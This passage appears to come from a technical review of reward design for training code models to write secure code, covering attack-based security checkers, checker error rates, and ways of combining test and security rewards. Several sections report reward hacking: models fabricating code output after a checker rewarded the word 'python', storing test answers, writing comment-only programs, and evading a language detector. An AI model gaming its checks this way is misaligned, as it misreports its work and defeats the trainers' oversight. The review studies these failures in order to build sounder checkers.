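The attacks in this experiment were fixed before training. Generating new probes at every step would have taken too much compute, so a small model, Qwen3-8B, read the untrained model's solutions and wrote one set of probes for each task. Training reused them for all 50 passes through the data, so the model could have learned to resist those inputs rather than that kind of attack in general. The gains on held-out tasks suggest it learned something more general, but adaptive attacks might teach it more, and Le and colleagues name them as future work. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues trained the test writer alongside the coder so that the functional tests kept up with the code.

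FALCON is also limited to what its probes and detectors can observe. The attacker's instructions forbid any dependence on the clock, so code with a timing leak like the one in Django would earn the full security reward. Someone has to write detectors for new kinds of weakness, and running the attacks takes more computation than reading the code.

### Whether analysers or tests make better rewards

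Yao and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, REAL's analyser was a better reward than safety tests at every model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the analyser led by 30 points on SecCodePLT+ and by about 9 points on SafeSQL's database tasks.

Yao and colleagues counted a program as secure if their own analyser found nothing, while Le and colleagues ran the benchmark's safety tests. These measures can disagree. If a program makes its input safe in a way that the analyser doesn't recognise, it passes the tests but the analyser marks it as insecure. Training on tests doesn't discourage such code. Training on the analyser doesn't discourage flaws that the analyser has no rule for, even though the tests may catch them. Each measure therefore favours rewards of its own kind. FALCON didn't grade its own results, but the safety tests judge programs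 by running them, as FALCON does.

Comparing scores across the studies gives a rough idea of how much REAL's gains depended on its analyser. With 7 billion parameters, models trained on REAL's reward had a joint rate of 62 percent by the analyser and 57 percent by the tests, so most of the gain seems genuine. With 3 billion parameters, the rates were 60 and 39 percent, so much of the apparent gain disappears. But Yao and colleagues used a different training algorithm, so the change from analyser to tests may not explain the whole difference.

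None of Le and colleagues' runs used the safety tests as the reward, so their results don't refute the claim about those tests. FALCON beat the analyser, but it also tries more varied attacks than a short list of fixed tests would. To settle the dispute, someone would have to train three copies of the same model, one each with the analyser, the safety tests and FALCON as the reward, then grade all three with attacks that a separate team wrote.

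### Secure code in real repositories

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained programs, but Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 feature requests in real open-source Python projects. In each case, a developer had added the feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The benchmark removes the feature, and an agent must write it again from a request that doesn't mention security. The functional tests must pass on the old vulnerable version, and the security tests must fail on that version and pass on the fixed one.

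The table gives the percentage of tasks that leading agents solved at different times. The agents ran in different software, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 21.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 |

The last row comes from tests by the security company Endor Labs, which Haynes (2026) reported in September in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. Even for Claude Fable 5.1, only about 43 percent of the code that passed the functional tests also passed the security tests, up from about 21 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

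Some of the successes also came from memory. Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5.1. In 16 of them, the model had recalled the project's code from training, though it often implemented the fix differently.

Hints do little to close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness to avoid, its joint rate rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, and slightly fewer of its programs worked. FALCON's feedback helped by a similar amount on SusVibes, raising GPT-5.4's joint rate from 20.3 to 25.3 percent, averaged over three agent programs. On CWEval, it raised the GPT-5.4 models' joint rates by 24 or 25 points. An agent's change to a large project can go wrong in more places, so the attacker probably misses more.

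### Turning past fixes into attacks

Once a vulnerability has been fixed, the attack is often public. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to write exploit tests for training, starting from a fix in a real project. One agent, without access to the code, reads the public reports on the vulnerability and describes what an attacker must never be able to do and the different ways an attacker could try to do it. A second agent turns each of these attacks into a test. The system accepts the tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed version.

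Developers who fix a vulnerability often write tests for it, but these tend to check how the fix works instead of whether the attack fails. For example, the machine learning library Keras once had a flaw that let a saved model run hidden code when somebody opened the file. The developers' test requires an error message containing the words "arbitrary code execution". One agent's solution refused the file with a different message, and another loaded it in a way that couldn't run the code. The test rejected both solutions, although they were safe. AuraForge's test hides code in a saved model, opens the file and checks whether the code ran.

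Wang and colleagues ran both sets of tests on 2,450 working solutions to 347 tasks. The developers' tests caught 98.3 percent of the vulnerable solutions and AuraForge's caught 98.6 percent, but the developers' tests also rejected 16.7 percent of the secure solutions, compared with 2.8 percent for AuraForge's. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure one, so a reward based on them would have reinforced no secure solution to those tasks.

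The rates for catching vulnerable solutions are probably too high. When both sets of tests gave the same verdict, Wang and colleagues assumed it was right, so they couldn't count flaws that both had missed. They investigated only the 179 disagreements, using a language model that attacked each program. They then checked 33 of the model's verdicts by hand and overturned two. The lower rate of false rejects is more reliable, because it depends on the cases they investigated.

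Attacks that try to exhaust a program's time or memory remain a weak point for this kind of testing. Half of AuraForge's 18 false rejects came from limits on time or memory, and even the official fix sometimes exceeded them. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates exploit tests for web servers, reports that resource-exhaustion tests often fail programs over requirements the task never specified, although a manual review of 71 of its tests found only one that was unsound.

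AuraForge's tests also have a narrower purpose than FALCON's probes. They target a specific flaw that has occurred before, so they should be much better at catching it. But if an agent avoids that flaw and introduces a different one, its code will probably pass.

Wang and colleagues built 679 tasks in three languages in this way. They have used the tests to choose examples for fine-tuning, but not yet as a reward in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests. On SusVibes, the smaller model's share of solutions that were correct rose from 12.9 to 28.0 percent, and the share that were both correct and secure rose from 2.1 to 5.9 percent. Selecting examples with the developers' tests instead gave 22.0 and 4.8 percent.

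The difference between 5.9 and 4.8 percent is two tasks out of 186. AuraForge also supplied more training tasks, because many fixes have no developers' tests. Most of the improvement was in writing code that works. Among the correct solutions, the share that was secure rose only from about 16 to 21 percent.

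## How much checker error training can tolerate

Every checker described so far makes mistakes, but training can still work because it only needs good programs to receive more reward than bad ones on average. The checker's error rates determine the size of that gap. Whether the gap lasts depends largely on whether the errors are random or repeat every time the model writes the same program.

### The gap between good and bad programs

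Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its errors depend only on whether a program is truly good. Let a be the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. A good program earns 1 − r on average and a bad one earns a. The difference is

J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts good and bad programs at the same rate, such as a coin toss or a checker that accepts everything. It is negative if the checker accepts bad programs at a higher rate than good ones.

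GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes whatever good and bad programs earn in common and leaves J. It then divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of good programs exceeds that of bad ones by

J / σ, where σ = √(q × (1 − q))

and q is the share of programs that the checker accepts. A smaller σ makes the gap larger, so the division can offset part of the loss from a low J. It can't offset all of it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the gap with errors is never larger than the gap with a perfect checker.

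The division also means that the two kinds of error can shrink the gap by different amounts. If one program in ten is good, a perfect checker gives a gap of 3.33. A checker that rejects half the good programs has a J of 0.5 and a gap of 2.29. One that accepts half the bad programs has the same J but a gap of only 1.01, because most programs are bad and errors on them make the rewards vary much more. If nine programs in ten are good, the last two gaps swap, so false accepts do more harm on hard tasks and false rejects do more on easy ones. These figures assume large groups. With eight rollouts per group and one good program in ten, the gap is about 1.2 for the checker that rejects good programs and 0.9 for the one that accepts bad ones, since a checker that rarely accepts programs leaves many groups with none accepted.

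Of the six hotel functions, only E is good, and none of the checks rejects it, so r is 0 and only false accepts matter.

| Reward | Bad programs accepted | J | J / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Passes all four tests | B, D | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Passes the security check | A, C, D | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Passes all three | D | 0.8 | 1.70 |
| Perfect checker | none | 1.0 | 2.68 |

These values depend on the mix of candidates. Once a model stops making syntax errors, it no longer writes programs like F. The other four bad programs all run, so J for the running reward is then 0, although the check has not changed. J can also be negative. If the tests required the rooms in a fixed order and both B and E returned them in another, only D would pass. The false-accept rate would be 0.2 and the false-reject rate 1, so J would be −0.2, and training would favour the table of stored answers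 over the correct function.

### J for security checkers

Security papers usually count a detected flaw as the positive case, so their false negatives are false accepts here and their false positives are false rejects. Confusing the two error rates doesn't change J, because the formula adds them, but it would mislead readers about which programs are mistakenly rewarded in training.

In Le and colleagues' measurements on CWEval, CodeQL missed 66.42 percent of the insecure cases and flagged 17.95 percent of the secure ones, so its J is 1 − 0.6642 − 0.1795, or about 0.16. The two stages of FALCON that don't use a language model missed 2.62 percent and wrongly flagged 2.33 percent, for a J of about 0.95. GPT-5.2 had a J of about 0.22 when it read the code and 0.76 when it read a record of what the code did. In the small sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, J for reading code was even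 lower, from 0 to 0.14 across all five tools.

FALCON's J of 0.95 is closer to an upper limit than to the value in training, because it applies to inputs the benchmark supplied. If FALCON's own probes triggered only half of the flaws, it would catch about 49 percent of the insecure programs and its J would be about 0.46.

### When the errors are random

Rad and colleagues model how the share of bad programs changes during GRPO training. In their model, the share shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is 0 and grows if J is negative. The size of J affects only the speed of the change, so training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

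To test the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
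| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The results match the predicted directions. Training helped the model even when the checker rejected 70 percent of the correct programs, but a checker that was only slightly misleading ruined the model. The length limit may have contributed to that collapse, because a failing model tends to write answers that exceed it, and the training software gives those a reward of 0, which lowers J further.

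The two rows with a J of 0.3 also fit the effect of the standard deviation. Most of this model's programs were wrong, so false accepts should do more harm than false rejects, and they did. Late in training, when most programs are right, the theory predicts that false rejects do more harm. The share of bad programs should then fall in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, if the checker never rejects a good program, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

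All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it does in the many GRPO systems that penalise the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and random errors weaken the reward, so the model ends up closer to the reference copy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lead to a strictly lower final accuracy under this penalty, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own analysis. The "rate, not fate" result applies to training without the penalty.

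If the error rates are known, the training program can correct for them. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of learned reward models from data and adjusted the training updates to compensate. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics but only up to 1.5 on code. Their correction assumes that the errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

### Equal error rates with different effects

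In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried several ways of adding random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and evaluated the model on 90 others with the true test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for the whole group of programs written for a task. The choice was random in each round, so a task with inverted results in one round would usually have correct ones in the next.

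Inverting 5 to 20 percent of the groups lowered the average test score by less than 1 percentage point from 89.0 percent, the score without errors. At 30 percent the loss was 2 points, and at 40 percent the score dropped sharply. These estimates are uncertain. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. An earlier version of the paper, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, reported losses within 2 points at up to 15 percent.

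Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its error-free value. This factor equals J, because both error rates are p. When p is 20 percent, J is 0.6, so 60 percent of the average signal remains.

Errors in single programs did more damage than errors in whole groups at the same rate. With the results of 10 percent of single programs inverted, the best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent with 10 percent of groups inverted and 90.0 percent without errors. Only two runs tested errors in single programs, but GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed a similar pattern. A group in which all eight programs fail shows a possible reason. Inverting all eight results gives the programs equal rewards, so the model still learns nothing from them. Inverting one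 result makes a failed program look like the only success, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65.

Some models also tolerate more random error than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions, and 75.9 percent with no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

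Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B's best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. A judge may make the same mistake whenever it sees similar code, so its errors are not random flips.

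### When the checker repeats its mistakes

The formula for J assumes that every bad program has the same chance of being accepted. In the hotel example, the tests accept 40 percent of the bad programs, but they always accept B and D and never accept A, C or F.

If the errors were random, each bad program would pass 40 percent of the time and E would pass every time. E would have a higher average reward than the others and would gradually replace them. The real tests always pass B and D, so these programs get the same reward as E. Training removes A, C and F, leaving B, D and E. The tests now accept every bad program the model still writes, so the false-accept rate has risen from 0.4 to 1 and J has fallen from 0.6 to 0. If B, D and E started out equally common and grew at the same pace, E would level off at a third of the model's output.

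A J measured before training can therefore be misleading, because training changes which bad programs the model writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker is easy to build. They added errors to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. As in the earlier studies, moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Errors that depended on the content of the answer had three outcomes.

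One checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation. This delayed the models' improvement until they learned to avoid the notation, but they then improved almost as much as usual. Even rejecting every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

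**Plateau.** Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly everything the models wrote, so the rewards were almost all equal and learning stalled. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The model began its answers with that word but mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly.

When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model started writing code and making up the code's output. For the problem above, one such answer was about −33.05, while the correct result is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 percent with an exact checker, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" error and 0.6 percent with the "python" error.

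Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many different three-token phrases. They found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the untrained model already used the phrase, and on whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than the model's other answers. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, and common phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually disappeared before the model could learn to exploit them.

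The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how accurate the trained models would be. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false-accept rate, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

When one training step in ten used the exact checker, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

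These are artificial errors on simple arithmetic, but similar errors occur in code. The security detector that Yao and colleagues used as a reward accepted programs that contained only comments. Such programs are easy to write and never do the task, so they belong in the same category as "python".

### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how errors in a real test suite affect training. The study used MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and MBPP+, an extended version that adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one condition and only the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

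The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than the model trained on the extra tests. But on 292 held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Both models had improved by roughly 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, so a lack of learning doesn't explain the small gap.

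During training, the original tests accepted 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang examined all of them using written rules and found that 47.6 percent were truly wrong. The wrong programs were concentrated in certain tasks, so the interval around that figure is wide, from 36 to 61 percent. In the other cases, the extra tests were mistaken, used inputs that the task ruled out, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The estimate started at 68.8 percent and fell as Zhang found more such cases. The share was 45.4 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 62.8 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, two other small models.

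The extra tests are therefore an imperfect checker, and the experiment compares two test suites with different errors. This probably doesn't explain the small gap. The held-out scores came from the same kind of tests that one of the models had trained on, which should have made the gap larger.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

Zhang interprets the results as selection. The model already made these mistakes, and the tests failed to discourage them, but training didn't teach the model to look for weak tests. Several findings support this interpretation:

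- The extra tests rejected 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. A model that was learning to exploit the tests should have shown a clear rise.
- The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 wrong outputs that kept recurring in training. Among the falsely accepted programs, 9 of the 11 were at least as common before training as after it.
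- The model didn't settle on one successful trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain the lack of growth. When a wrong program and a right one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. The update pushes the model entirely in the wrong direction only when every accepted program in a group is a false accept. Such groups made up 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, and their share didn't grow either.

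The difference from Egashira and colleagues' results probably comes from how many problems reward the same mistake. Writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success reinforced a habit that also worked on the others. A missing edge case in one MBPP task earns a reward only on that task. A table of stored answers would be more like writing "python", because a model that can see the tests can use the same method on any task.

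Zhang later trained the other two models in new 800-step runs, and the share of these one-sided groups still didn't grow. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder than for Llama, where a rise of about four points over the run would have gone unnoticed 63 percent of the time. These runs also used the same 250 tasks.

The study doesn't show what happens with larger models or longer training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to find exploits that a stronger model would, and the tasks are short functions that offer few ways to cheat the tests. The copied kernels in Kevin suggest that GRPO can amplify an exploit once a larger model starts using it.

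An average can also hide worse results on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. Zhang hadn't planned this comparison, and five tasks accounted for most of the difference. For DeepSeek-Coder, the difference was in the opposite direction, so it may be due to chance.

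### Finding the errors before training

The same study includes a way to find weak tests that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, the extra tests rejected 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false accepts, although some of those repairs would have been to the extra tests.

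Sampling finds only mistakes that the untrained model already makes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for others by fuzzing the checker, which means testing it with many generated inputs, in this case answers written to fool it. Ray gave each answer to two versions of a checker, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. Any answer that only the buggy version accepted was a possible false accept.

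The code tasks were simple functions, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. The wrong answers included programs that stored the visible tests, printed the expected result instead of returning it, or failed on unusual inputs. The buggy checker accepted about 56 percent of them. Ray then fixed the checker one step at a time. In that test, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 55 percent to 26 percent when it stopped accepting printed text, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests. The buggy checkers for mathematics and for structured commands to other software accepted 83 and 87 percent of wrong answers.

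We can't infer much about real checkers from these rates, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the answers that exploited them. The zero applies only to the generated cases. Ray also didn't train a language model. Simple search programs that received the buggy checkers' rewards learned to choose wrong answers, but they chose from a fixed set of templates.

Ray also tested existing tools, including Math-Verify, a widely used checker for mathematical answers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could interpret only 76 percent of all the answers, while Math-Verify could interpret 90 percent. Making a checker stricter can therefore make it reject correct answers, so the generated cases need to include correct programs written in unusual ways.

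Neither method shows what a model will write after thousands of updates. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model may be learning to exploit the checker's mistakes.

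## Combining the three signals in one reward

In the hotel example, requiring all three checks separated good programs from bad ones better than any single check did. But GRPO trains on a single advantage per program, so the designer has to choose how to combine the three results into one number. This choice matters most when the checks disagree, as when candidate B passes the tests but is open to injection, while A and C pass the security check but fail tests.

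### Five designs

Let T be the share of tests a program passes, and let S be 1 if the security check finds nothing and 0 otherwise. There are five main ways to combine them:

- A ladder gives credit for each stage in a fixed order. For example, a program could earn 0 if it doesn't run, 1 if it runs, 2 if it also passes every test, and 3 if it passes the security check as well.
- A weighted average is α × S + (1 − α) × T, often with a separate penalty for code that doesn't run.
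- A gate gives 1 to a program that passes every check and 0 to all others. A softer version multiplies the scores, S × T.
- A staged schedule changes the reward during training, for example from running to T, and then to S × T.
- A constraint sets a minimum for one signal while training raises another. For example, training could raise T as far as possible while keeping the share of insecure programs below 5 percent.

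The ladder resolves conflicts between the signals by ranking them. B earns more than A and C because the tests come before the security check, and swapping the two would make B earn less than both. In a weighted average, a high score on one signal makes up for a low score on the other. The empty function A earns α and the injectable query B earns 1 − α, so their rewards always add up to 1, and no choice of weight can lower both. A gate gives no reward to any program on which the signals conflict. Under a schedule, which program earns more depends on the current stage, and under a constraint, it depends on whether the model is meeting the minimum.

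### The six hotel functions under four rewards

The table gives the reward and then the advantage for each of the six candidates, which form one GRPO group. The average uses equal weights and gives −1 to code that doesn't run, as REAL does. The product and the gate give 0 to code that doesn't run. The ladder is the one described above.

| Candidate | Average | Ladder | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
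| A: empty function | 0.5, +0.06 | 1, −0.60 | 0, −0.93 | 0, −0.71 |
| B: open to injection | 0.5, +0.06 | 2, +0.30 | 0, −0.93 | 0, −0.71 |
| C: wrong condition | 0.75, +0.43 | 1, −0.60 | 0.5, +0.19 | 0, −0.71 |
| D: stored answers | 1, +0.79 | 3, +1.21 | 1, +1.30 | 1, +1.41 |
| E: correct and secure | 1, +0.79 | 3, +1.21 | 1, +1.30 | 1, +1.41 |
| F: syntax error | −1, −2.13 | 0, −1.51 | 0, −0.93 | 0, −0.71 |

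The average mildly reinforces both the empty function and the injectable query, because F's −1 lowers the group's mean to 0.46, just below their 0.5. Without F, the mean is 0.75 and A and B each get an advantage of −1.12, so the fault disappears once the model stops making syntax errors. The problem is worst early in training, or on tasks where much of the code doesn't run. It need not ruin training, since Yao and colleagues got their large gains in joint rate with this kind of average.

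The gate penalises A and B but gives no signal when no program passes. If the group contained only A, B, C and F, every reward would be 0. This would happen often at the start of training. Before training, the smallest of Yao and colleagues' models had a joint rate of 4 percent and the largest had 11 percent. If all tasks were equally hard, no program would pass the gate in 72 percent of groups of eight from the smallest model and 39 percent from the largest. The real figures would be higher because tasks vary in difficulty.

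The product is a compromise. In the group of A, B, C and F, it gives C an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model still learns something, but it also learns C's wrong condition. Wu and colleagues use a product in part of SecCoderX's reward, where they multiply the security score by a length score meant to protect functionality. But when they removed the length score, functionality rose by 0.8 points and the share of secure programs fell by 5.7 points. They suggest that the length limit helps by keeping the model's search close to small repairs.

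No scheme in the table separates D from E, because the two programs get the same verdict on every check. Combining checks doesn't correct an error shared by all of them, and it may not correct an error in only one. When Le and colleagues combined unit tests with a security score from reading the code, their smaller model's joint rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising.

### Ladders from 2022 to 2026

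*CodeRL* (2022) used four fixed rewards: −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and 1 for passing every test. *StepCoder* (2024) kept the same values for failures. In both systems, most of the reward range lies between failing a test and passing every test.

In the early results, many programs moved up only one step. Liu and colleagues found that training with RLTF reduced errors, especially syntax errors, and increased the number of programs that passed. But more programs also ran and gave wrong answers, and timeouts rose slightly, because a program that no longer has a syntax error can still fail in other ways. StepCoder also reduced compile errors, while crashes and wrong answers remained more common.

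In SecureCodeRL, Sijwali and Saha let a program earn most of the functional score before it passes any tests. The score is 0 for code that doesn't parse, 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 for code that runs without an error and 0.6 for code that prints anything. A program that passes k of its T tests earns 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T. The full reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from the static analyser Bandit.

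Sijwali and Saha tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on only 20 prompts. The best version's code parsed on 60 percent of the prompts, compared with 45 percent for the fine-tuned model it ultimately came from, a difference of three prompts. It passed at least one test on one prompt, while the other versions passed none. Code from two other versions trained with PPO parsed on only 15 and 25 percent of prompts. Sijwali and Saha didn't train a version with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, so we can't tell from the pilot whether partial credit helped.

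It doesn't show anything about the security reward either. Bandit found no problems in any program, including those that didn't parse, so every program got the full security score. The published average rewards are also too low to have come from the ladder. The fine-tuned model should have averaged at least 0.45 from its parse rate and security score alone, but the paper reports 0.40. The lower figure would fit a functional score that counted only the tests passed.

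RLPF, the system that Jing and colleagues trained to write fast programs, keeps the rewards for failure small:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code to extract | −0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
| Compiles but doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | at least 0.15 |

A correct program's reward is the share it closes of the gap in running time between a slow baseline and an expert's version, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and 0.10 if it matches the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a correct program that takes 6 seconds closes half the gap and earns 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66.

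Small rewards for failure don't weaken the signal when every program fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven programs don't compile and one runs but prints a wrong answer, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 on either reward scale. The scales give different results when the group also contains a success. If one program earns a reward of 1, one prints a wrong answer and six don't compile (or, in Python, don't parse), the wrong answer gets +1.11 with SecureCodeRL's functional score, half the correct program's advantage. With RLPF's rewards it gets −0.11. (SecureCodeRL used PPO, so this compares only the two scales.) But RLPF keeps the wrong answer's advantage low only if the correct program is fast. If the correct program is no faster than the baseline and earns only 0.15, the wrong answer gets +1.24.

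The evidence that RLPF's ladder made the model more accurate is fairly weak. Removing the ladder lowered the share of correct programs by about 15 points, but removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered it by about as much, and removing only the 0.16 bonus for beating the baseline lowered it by 14. Those bonuses apply only to programs that are already correct, so removing them shouldn't reduce correctness that much, and chance may explain much of all three drops. The RLPF model also wrote more programs that failed to compile or run than a model trained on correctness alone, 90 compared with 60 on the 306 test tasks.

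The evidence for rewarding speed is stronger. Among correct programs, 37 percent of those from the model trained on correctness alone were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15 percent of those from RLPF.

### When a model settles on a lower rung

Partial credit helps a model explore when programs that earn one level of reward are close to programs that earn the next. For example, a program that computes the right number but never prints it needs only one more line. If training makes programs that print their results more common, correct programs should become more common too. The blank web pages in BoT-GRPO were not close to working apps in this way, since a model can keep varying an empty page without getting closer to a working app.

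A model can also settle for programs that run but don't solve the problem, because a real attempt might crash. Suppose it can either print a fixed guess, which always runs, or attempt a real solution, which is fully correct with probability q and crashes otherwise. With SecureCodeRL's functional score, the guess earns 0.6 and the attempt earns q + 0.2 × (1 − q) on average, so the attempt is better only if it succeeds more than half the time. With RLPF's rewards, assuming a correct program earns 1, the attempt is better once it succeeds about 5 percent of the time. An attempt that runs but prints a wrong answer earns as much as the guess, so only crashes make an attempt risky.

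Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested the effect of adding a reward for running when a model is already rewarded for passing tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. One version got two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for correct answers under a length limit. A second version also got a reward of 1 for every program that ran without a compile or runtime error. The table shows the effect of adding that reward, in percent, when the researchers normalised each reward separately, a method described below.

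| Benchmark | Programs with errors | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 23.5 → 18.8 | 68.3 → 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 13.2 → 2.5 | 65.8 → 65.6 |
| Codeforces | 5.6 → 1.8 | 71.2 → 69.4 |
| TACO | 36.2 → 28.0 | 48.4 → 45.1 |

The extra reward made programs run more often but didn't make them more correct. With ordinary GRPO, errors also fell, and the share of tests passed rose by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on three benchmarks and fell by 0.7 on the fourth. Before training, the model already passed 28 to 47 percent of the tests, so it could start learning without the extra reward.

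Liu and colleagues also found that a model tends to learn the easier reward first, whatever its weight. On mathematics problems, they gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy initially fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to a quarter had a clear effect.

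Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of answers exceeding the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

For secure code, the same idea would give credit for security only to programs that pass every test:

reward = T + S if T = 1, otherwise T

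The empty function then earns nothing for being safe. B earns 1, while D and E earn 2. B still gets an advantage of +0.10 among the six candidates because most of the others do worse. The condition stops a model from earning the security reward with useless code, but an insecure program can still earn the test reward.

A training schedule can drop an earlier reward once it is no longer needed, as in the staged runs by Ouyang and colleagues. When security is one of the goals, however, the last stage has to keep the earlier checks. Yao and colleagues' largest model almost stopped writing safe database queries when it trained on tests alone, so a schedule that taught security first and then switched to tests alone could undo the security training.

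### Normalising each reward separately

Systems that use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards up and then normalise the total. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, describes one such combination for secure code, with rewards for compiling, passing static analysis and using the right format.

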